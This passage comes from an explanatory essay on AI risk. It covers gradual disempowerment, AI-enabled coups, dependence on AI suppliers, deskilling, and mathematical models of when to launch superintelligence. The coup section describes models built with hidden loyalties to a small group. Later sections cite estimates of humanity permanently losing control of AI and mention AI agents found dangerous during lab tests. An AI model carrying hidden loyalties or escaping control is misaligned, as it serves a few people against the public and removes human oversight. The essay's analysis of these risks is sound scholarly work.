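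Retired people are another possible counterexample. Most don't work or serve in the army, yet democracies spend a great deal on them, in part because they vote. Governments could also replace lost taxes on wages fairly easily. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 is wages taxed at 30%, and other income is untaxed. The government collects 18. If AI doubles output to 200 but wages fall to 20, the wage tax raises only 6, and a tax of about 7% on all other income would make up the missing 12. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly projects that much of the protection will come from meeting people's needs after AI displaces their labour.

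In a 2025 blog post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Jan Kulveit replied that such answers often just move the problem elsewhere. People who worry about the economy expect the state to redistribute wealth, but they don't explain why the state would keep serving citizens it no longer needed. Pensioners no longer work, but they live in countries where most voters still work or expect to retire themselves.

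*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of disempowerment assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people gradually lose their influence. Workers who saw their jobs disappearing could vote for restrictions or go on strike while employers still needed them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread over decades, think many people will move into jobs controlling AI instead of losing all economic value. The argument for disempowerment is therefore much stronger if AI becomes better than people at nearly everything, including supervision, before they can organise.

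In 2024, about 84% of the US federal government's revenue came from taxes on personal income and payrolls. If that share fell steeply while companies earned more from AI, it would be an early sign that the government was becoming less dependent on working people, but it would not show that the government had begun to neglect them.

### Power in fewer hands

A small group might use AI to gain power long before most people lost their influence. Rulers have usually needed many others to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hardliners who had seized power in Moscow wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament building. The officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

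Suppose an illegal plan needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that they all go along with it and keep it secret is about one in 23,000. If AI did most of the work and the plan needed only ten people, that chance would be about 90%. Real people influence one another, so their refusals are not independent, but a plan that needs fewer people still gives fewer chances for someone to object.

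Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a few people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. A company's leaders could build hidden loyalties into a model that the army later adopts, or keep the strongest models for themselves and use them to plan a coup. Forethought recommends that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that outside auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the most capable models. An AI trained to refuse illegal orders might even do so more reliably than a soldier who is afraid to disobey. But copies of one model would probably all respond the same way, so whoever controlled the training could decide whether they all obeyed.

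Governments also depend on suppliers they may not control. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the military six months to switch. A supplier's refusal can protect citizens from their government, but it also lets a few executives decide how a state may use a tool it has come to rely on.

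Smaller countries have less leverage. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, after the European Union, but not India, imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court. A tax office or hospital system that relied on a foreign company's AI could face a similar interruption over a dispute that didn't involve its own government. The institution could keep a freely available model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did, so that no company could withdraw it. But such models are usually weaker than the best commercial ones, and the institution would need staff to run them.

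### Why are autopilot and electricity tolerable?

People have long depended on machines and mostly benefited. Modern airliners fly on autopilot for most of a journey, and some hospital patients would soon die without electricity. Several safeguards limit the damage when these machines fail.

| Protection | Autopilot | Electricity | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | Pilots can fly by hand | Generators and batteries | Staff who still have the skill, or another model |
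| Practice | Regular simulator sessions | Hospitals test their generators | No general requirement to practise without AI |
| Choice of supplier | A few makers, under strict safety rules | Often one utility with a duty to serve everyone | A few leading companies, mostly free to refuse customers |
| Liability | Airlines must compensate victims' families | Utilities often owe little for power cuts, so vital users buy backups | Courts have settled few cases |

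Even in aviation, these protections came partly from disasters. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot switched off, the crew put the aircraft into a stall, and all 228 people on board died. American regulators later required airline pilots to practise full stalls in simulators. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures. People may therefore keep a physical skill better than the judgement needed to take over from automation, and judgement is much of what AI now supplies.

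Electricity is easier to back up than AI because a generator provides the same thing as the grid. An organisation that has replaced people with AI can't hire and train them during an outage. If the Swedish screening programme had cut its radiologists by 44% to match the lighter workload, it would have only 56% of the radiologists it needed whenever the AI stopped. It could postpone screening for a few days, but a government using AI to defend its computer networks couldn't postpone defending them.

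An AI failure can also go unnoticed, unlike a power cut. Before any independent test, hundreds of American hospitals were using a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers later checked it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Each doctor saw only a few patients at a time, so none could see the overall pattern.

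Liability gives people less protection while the rules are unclear. A doctor may face a claim for following bad advice from an AI or ignoring good advice. Sánchez cites a September 2026 report that the body handling negligence claims for England's health service had received its first claims in which AI might have played a part.

### Keeping people competent

One proposal is to have people form their own opinion before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar methods on 199 people in 2021 and found that they reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the advice did. But participants liked these methods less, and a busy office might abandon them. The methods may also make people too attached to their first answer, as the pathologists seemed to be.

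Teaching people about AI's faults is cheaper but may not be enough. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those given sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect of the bad advice.

An AI tool's effect on learners depends heavily on its design. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported an experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school students. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% worse on an exam taken without it than students who had never had the chatbot. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help largely avoided this harm. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a 54-person trial of a programming tutor that withholds complete solutions and lets learners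 run and correct their own code. Its users improved more than those with an unrestricted chatbot, but the researchers were testing their own product.

Employers and schools can also test people without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming website and found that signs of AI-assisted practice were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to elite contests that forbid AI. The researchers think these contests may select people who use AI to learn and exclude those who let it do the work. If so, an AI-free exam could identify competent supervisors, but it wouldn't necessarily produce more of them.

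Regular work without AI may do less to preserve skills than expected. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies unaided after AI arrived, and their detection rate still fell. Practising for a complete loss of the technology could be more useful. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, then resumed in 2015 because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. A ministry could rehearse a week without its main AI supplier to find out which services would stop.

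Sánchez proposes routinely checking how well doctors work without AI and how often they overrule it, but nobody has shown that such checks make patients safer. Testing doctors without AI on real patients could also lead to deaths. At the detection rates in the Swedish trial, radiologists screening 10,000 women without AI would miss about 14 cancers that they would have found with it. Hospitals can avoid this risk by testing radiologists on old mammograms with known outcomes, much as airlines test pilots in simulators.

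## Is it safer to wait for advanced AI or to build it soon?

Nobody can rehearse the launch of a superintelligence, so people who disagree about when to attempt it have used simple mathematical models to compare the options. In these models, the launch itself is dangerous, but if it succeeds, the AI protects people from other dangers.

### Binder's model

In 2021 the physicist Damon Binder published a model with only two risks. Until launch, humanity runs a background risk of d a year. The launch itself carries a transition risk p, which safety research lowers at a rate of k a year. If the launch succeeds, AI ends the background risk for good. The chance of surviving both risks after a wait of T years is therefore the chance of getting through the wait multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well:

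survival = e^(−dT) × (1 − p₀e^(−kT))

Here p₀ is the transition risk today. Further waiting lowers the chance of a successful launch by d × (1 − p) a year, because a catastrophe may strike a world that would have launched successfully. It also raises that chance by k × p a year, because the launch becomes safer. Waiting makes sense as long as the increase exceeds the decrease. The two are equal when p = d/(d + k), and that is the time to launch.

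Suppose that launching advanced AI today would carry a 10% risk, and that this risk falls by 10% a year. If the background risk from other causes is 0.1% a year, people should wait 23 years, until the launch risk has fallen to about 1%. Their overall chance of survival is then about 97%, compared with 90% if they launch at once. If the background risk is 1% a year, they should wait only about one year, until the launch risk has fallen to 9%, and even that wait hardly improves their chances.

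Choosing the wrong launch date can lower the chance of survival. People who waited 23 years when the background risk was really 1% would have a 79% chance of survival instead of 90%. Those who launched after one year when it was really 0.1% would have a 91% chance instead of 97%. Someone who thought the two risk levels equally likely should wait about seven years.

### How large is the background risk?

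Only risks that AI would remove belong in d. A danger that superintelligence could do nothing about would be the same before and after the launch, so it gives no reason to hurry. The chance that someone builds a hostile superintelligence doesn't belong in d either, because it is already counted in the transition risk. Counting it twice would turn the danger of AI into an argument for building AI sooner. Misuse of weaker models already in circulation is harder to classify, since it would continue during a wait and a superintelligence might stop it.

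Toby Ord gave his personal estimates of existential risk over the next hundred years in *The Precipice* (2020). In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described earlier, superforecasters and experts estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100.

| Danger | Ord | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
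| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Everything except AI | about 9% | about 0.6% | about 3% |
| The same, per year | 0.09% | 0.008% | 0.04% |
| Best wait in the example above | 24 years | 48 years | 32 years |

The figures for everything except AI are approximate. Ord's is the sum of his separate estimates, and the tournament's are the median for all causes minus the median for AI, although medians do not subtract exactly. Ord also counts permanent collapse and inescapable tyranny as existential catastrophes, while the tournament's figures cover only extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

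Ord's yearly figure is more than ten times the superforecasters', but all three estimates imply waits of over 20 years. An almost immediate launch would require a background risk near 1% a year. The astronomer Martin Rees came closest to this in 2003, when he gave civilisation an even chance of surviving the century. That is about 0.7% a year and would shorten the wait to four years. But Rees meant a severe setback to civilisation, from which people might recover.

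Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a background risk of 0.1% a year, taken from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics. Stern assumed that figure in order to discount the future, so its closeness to Ord's figure is little reason for confidence. They also cite a study of past extinctions that puts natural risks, such as asteroids, below one in 870,000 a year. Almost all the background risk must therefore come from human activity.

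More than half of the risk that Ord attributes to dangers other than AI comes from unforeseen dangers and those he groups as "other". It is hard to say whether superintelligence would remove a danger that nobody has identified. Bostrom expects the background risk to rise as biotechnology improves, and if he is right, that would favour an earlier launch.

### How fast could safety improve?

The rate of safety progress matters as much as the background risk, and nobody has measured it. Binder's example assumes that the transition risk falls by about a tenth each year. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of pauses in AI development, a year of safety research cuts the later danger to about 36% of what it would have been. At that rate, the best wait in Binder's example is 4.5 years if the background risk is 0.1% a year, and 2.3 years if it is 1%. People who expect safety research to be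 productive therefore have less reason to argue about the background risk.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction between background and transition risk to AI development itself, instead of assuming a single dangerous launch. Each month of running a powerful model carries some danger, which he calls state hazard. Training a stronger model carries a further danger, step hazard, because nobody yet knows how it will behave. Slower development spreads the same improvements over more months, so it adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) makes the same point. A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard from existing models continues.

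Gan's main scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms the best human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI, with the two kinds of hazard contributing equally. If companies took twice as long but understood safety no better at each stage, the state hazard would double and that chance would rise to about 88%. In this model, slowing down helps only if researchers use the time to make AI safer.

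Gan then considers a regulator who promises to keep the danger near or below 1% a month and to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months, so that a rival cannot overtake. Without further safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. This would take about 17 of the 30 months available if they used all the company's computing power. The regulator could not keep both promises if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

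The company could keep both promises by spending the first months entirely on safety research and then developing the models at the original pace. By then it would have more chips, so it could repeat its original schedule with a smaller share of them and use the rest for safety. Under cautious assumptions that allow for less productive research, Gan estimates that this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, while customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures depend on the 75% estimate, a judgement rather than a measurement, which Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Agreements Have a Clock* and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* use the same 75% estimate, so their agreement with Gan is not independent evidence.

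### Counting ordinary death

Bostrom recommends much shorter waits than Binder's model does, largely because he takes a person-affecting view and so counts ordinary death as part of the background risk. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of just over 30. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, about 0.07% of people would die each year, and people would live another 1,400 years on average.

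The calculation assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 with it if they survive its launch. If an immediate launch has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on superintelligence curing ageing. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

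Most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch AI, given that waiting makes it safer. In his basic model, the best time is when the risk from launching has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is today's yearly death rate of 2.5%, m₁ is the death rate of 0.07% after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety improves. Since m₁ is tiny, this is almost exactly Binder's rule with a background risk of 2.5% a year. The two models therefore differ mainly in their moral assumptions. Someone who cares only about the survival of humanity would use a background risk of about 0.1% a year, while someone who cares only about the survival of people alive today would use 2.5%.

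The waits below follow from Bostrom's formula.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 4 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 5 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 5 years | 2 years |

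Fast progress on safety makes the wait short because the work is soon done. Very slow progress also makes it short, unless the starting risk is high, because people would die during a wait that added little safety. Binder's example, in which the risk starts at 10% and falls by 10% a year, would mean launching immediately here.

Bostrom then adds other preferences to the calculation. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about nine years. If people also value each future year 3% less than the one before, the wait rises to 11 years, because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the wait falls to just under seven years. Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, and adding a moderate dislike of such gambles raises the wait to a little over eight years.

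The best launch date for an individual can differ greatly from the average. In the same case, someone who expects to live another ten years should want a launch after about four months, while someone who expects to live another 60 years should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom adds that the poor and the ill have less to lose and more to gain, and he thinks giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an earlier launch.

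### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom doubts that safety improves at a constant rate. Before the most advanced systems exist, researchers have to practise on weaker ones. Once such a system is ready, they can study it directly and use it to help with their research. He expects safety to improve very rapidly for weeks or months and fast for about another year, with diminishing returns after that. In many versions of his model, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to get such a system ready quickly, even by speeding up development, and then pause for a few months or years before fully deploying it.

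The advice depends on that burst of safety progress. It also requires that researchers can study a finished system without losing control of it, and that its owners are willing to hold it back while competitors catch up. If the system were already dangerous in the laboratory, as OpenAI's agents were during tests in 2026, the pause would come too late to prevent some of the harm.

Bostrom also considers a planner who doesn't know how risky the system is but can test it before launch. In his example, a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing catastrophe. Such tests can identify a terrible system fairly quickly but are poor at distinguishing a fairly dangerous one from a safer one. A system with a 20% risk would pass three tests in a row about half the time, and one with a 10% risk would do so 73% of the time. The best plan is then to launch sooner after good results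 and later after bad ones, which is useful only if the people in charge are willing to stop when a result is bad.

If people became confident that medicine would reduce the effects of ageing by 90% within five years without superintelligence, Bostrom thinks waiting 50 years might make sense, because most people alive today could expect to survive the wait. But he thinks it more likely that systems just short of superintelligence would make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build bioweapons. That would be a reason to keep the pause short.

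He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than no pause. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause when it mattered. Development could move to less careful countries, or to the military if the rules made an exception for national security. The government might also build a powerful system of control to enforce the pause and keep that system afterwards. A temporary pause could become permanent if the people in power were always fairly young and healthy, since each new group would have its own reasons to delay the launch.

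Bostrom is least troubled by a pause in which the leading company uses its lead to work on safety, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. The lead may be only a few months, though. An international ban could last much longer but would be more likely to become permanent. He says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### Who may take the gamble?

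The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's people should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He expects most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. A survey could test that guess. A government could not settle the matter with a better estimate of life expectancy, because people may reasonably refuse a gamble that would lengthen their lives on average.

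Häggström, like many people who replied to Bostrom online, also objects to leaving out future generations. People alive today can care about those who come later, so even a calculation based on their own wishes should include this concern. Bostrom discusses love for children and grandchildren, but argues that love for parents and grandparents roughly cancels it out. His argument doesn't cover people who simply want humanity to continue.

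Even a modest concern for future generations justifies a much longer wait. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch for people alive now, in Bostrom's basic model, is after nine years, when the risk is 19%. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to protect later generations, they could wait almost 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6%. The benefit to them of launching at the earlier date is small compared with the extra danger to everyone who might live afterwards.

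Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people would pass his simple test if the remaining 3% each lived another 1,400 years or slightly more. Online critics found this horrifying and added that his original gamble is worse for anyone who cares about the future, because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild. Bostrom answered that killing people on purpose may differ morally from letting technology advance, even when the expected numbers match. He also said the simple test was not meant to show which risks are acceptable.

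Another weakness of the simple test is its assumption that any successful launch would give everyone a very long life, though companies or governments might not share the treatment. Even if a successful launch had only a 10% chance of curing ageing and otherwise changed nothing, a 77% risk of killing everyone would still be acceptable under the test. This is because the test counts 1,400 years of life as exactly 35 times as valuable as 40, so even a small chance of the longer life can outweigh the certainty of the shorter one. Bostrom partly corrects for this in his later models.

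Critics also say that his main calculations leave out other ways to extend life, such as medical research with narrow AI tools. He does calculate what would happen if death rates fell for other reasons, but does not estimate how likely that is. Slow clinical trials make a cure without superintelligence less likely to arrive soon, but treatments developed by superintelligence might also take years to prove safe.

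Binder pointed out that the people who decide may face more background risk than humanity does. In his example, a government that saw a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a nuclear war would launch advanced AI once the transition risk fell to 9%, although humanity as a whole should wait until it fell to 1%. Publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire. If it cut the risk from 12% to 8%, a selfish government might launch immediately instead of leaving time for someone more patient to make AI much safer. An elderly ruler who wanted to live longer could be in even more of a hurry.

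### Does faster growth make humanity safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner look at technology as a whole, not only AI. In their basic model, each level of technology carries its own yearly risk, and faster progress means less time at each level. Suppose a dangerous stage carries a risk of 0.2% a year. If it lasts 50 years, the chance of surviving it is about 90%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the chance rises to about 95%. Stopping progress would eventually be fatal, because even a risk of 0.1% a year gives humanity only a 50% chance of lasting about 700 years.

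This argument works only if more advanced technology eventually makes the world safe. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is eventually certain, however fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect the risk to fall. As people get richer, they gain less from additional spending and have more to lose, so they become willing to give up more income for safety. The yearly risk could then rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, as some kinds of pollution have done in countries that grew rich.

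In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, the yearly risk is 0.1% today and peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Suddenly advancing technology by ten years would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. In the 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is usually positive and may be high.

The result depends on governments responding sensibly to danger and on all technologies speeding up together. If dangerous technologies advance faster but safety measures arrive no sooner, acceleration can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. Building superintelligence soon would speed up one technology much more than the institutions and safety research around it, so a general argument for growth does not settle whether to do it.

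The conclusion also depends on the assumption that risk comes from having a technology rather than from developing it. A later passage of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), considers experiments that each carry their own risk. Doing them sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. But if doing many at once makes each more dangerous, for example because nobody has time to learn from one before starting the next, faster progress makes catastrophe more likely. This may apply to AI companies that develop several generations of models in a year.

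Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that growth favours unsafe AI over safe AI. According to *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, he thinks work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many teams and gains more from extra computing power. A richer world would then reach unsafe AI before safe AI. In the draft, which he wrote alone, Aschenbrenner conceded that catastrophe might be unavoidable if growth greatly increased the danger and safety research quickly became less productive.

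### Jones's model

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers how much danger people should accept for greater wealth. In his model, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that makes everyone richer but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Bostrom says in his summary of the paper that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

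Suppose that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that people initially value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. As they get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because 10% growth then only just makes up for a 1% chance of extinction.

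If each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount to wellbeing, people should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them about 55 times richer but carry a 33% chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds that if extra consumption quickly loses its value, people should tolerate very little risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

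Trammell and Aschenbrenner's optimistic result depends on the same assumption, that extra consumption loses its value fairly quickly. Otherwise, in their model, rich people would not spend enough on safety for humanity to survive indefinitely. Someone who finds this assumption plausible has reason to welcome economic growth in general, but also to reject large risks from AI in exchange for wealth. Jones found that people should accept far more risk if AI also lowers death rates, for much the same reason as in Bostrom's model.

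### Will the time of perils end?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the present danger is temporary. He argues that people who believe in a "time of perils" have mostly asserted, without giving strong reasons, that it will end. In his view, Aschenbrenner's work offers the best case for it, according to an online *Summary* of his paper. But he objects that the early model tied risk to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks seem to come from technology. If a rich society chose to consume less, that wouldn't stop someone from misusing a laboratory technique. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their current model answers this objection, because it lets technology raise the danger while policy lowers it. The model still assumes that enough spending on safety can outweigh any new danger, and that a government somewhere can do the spending on everyone's behalf.

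Thorstad also argues that reducing risk can be less valuable when the background risk is very high. If the risk were 20% in every century forever, humanity could expect to survive about four more centuries. Eliminating the risk for this century alone would add one century. The benefit becomes enormous only if the risk later falls and stays low.

His doubt applies to Binder's model, in which a successful launch ends the background risk forever. Superintelligence might do that, for example by detecting every new pathogen in time. But rival states could still misuse it, and it might invent new weapons as well as new defences. If it removed only half of a background risk of 0.1% a year, the best wait in Binder's example would rise from 23 years to 30. If it removed none, the background risk would be no reason to hurry.
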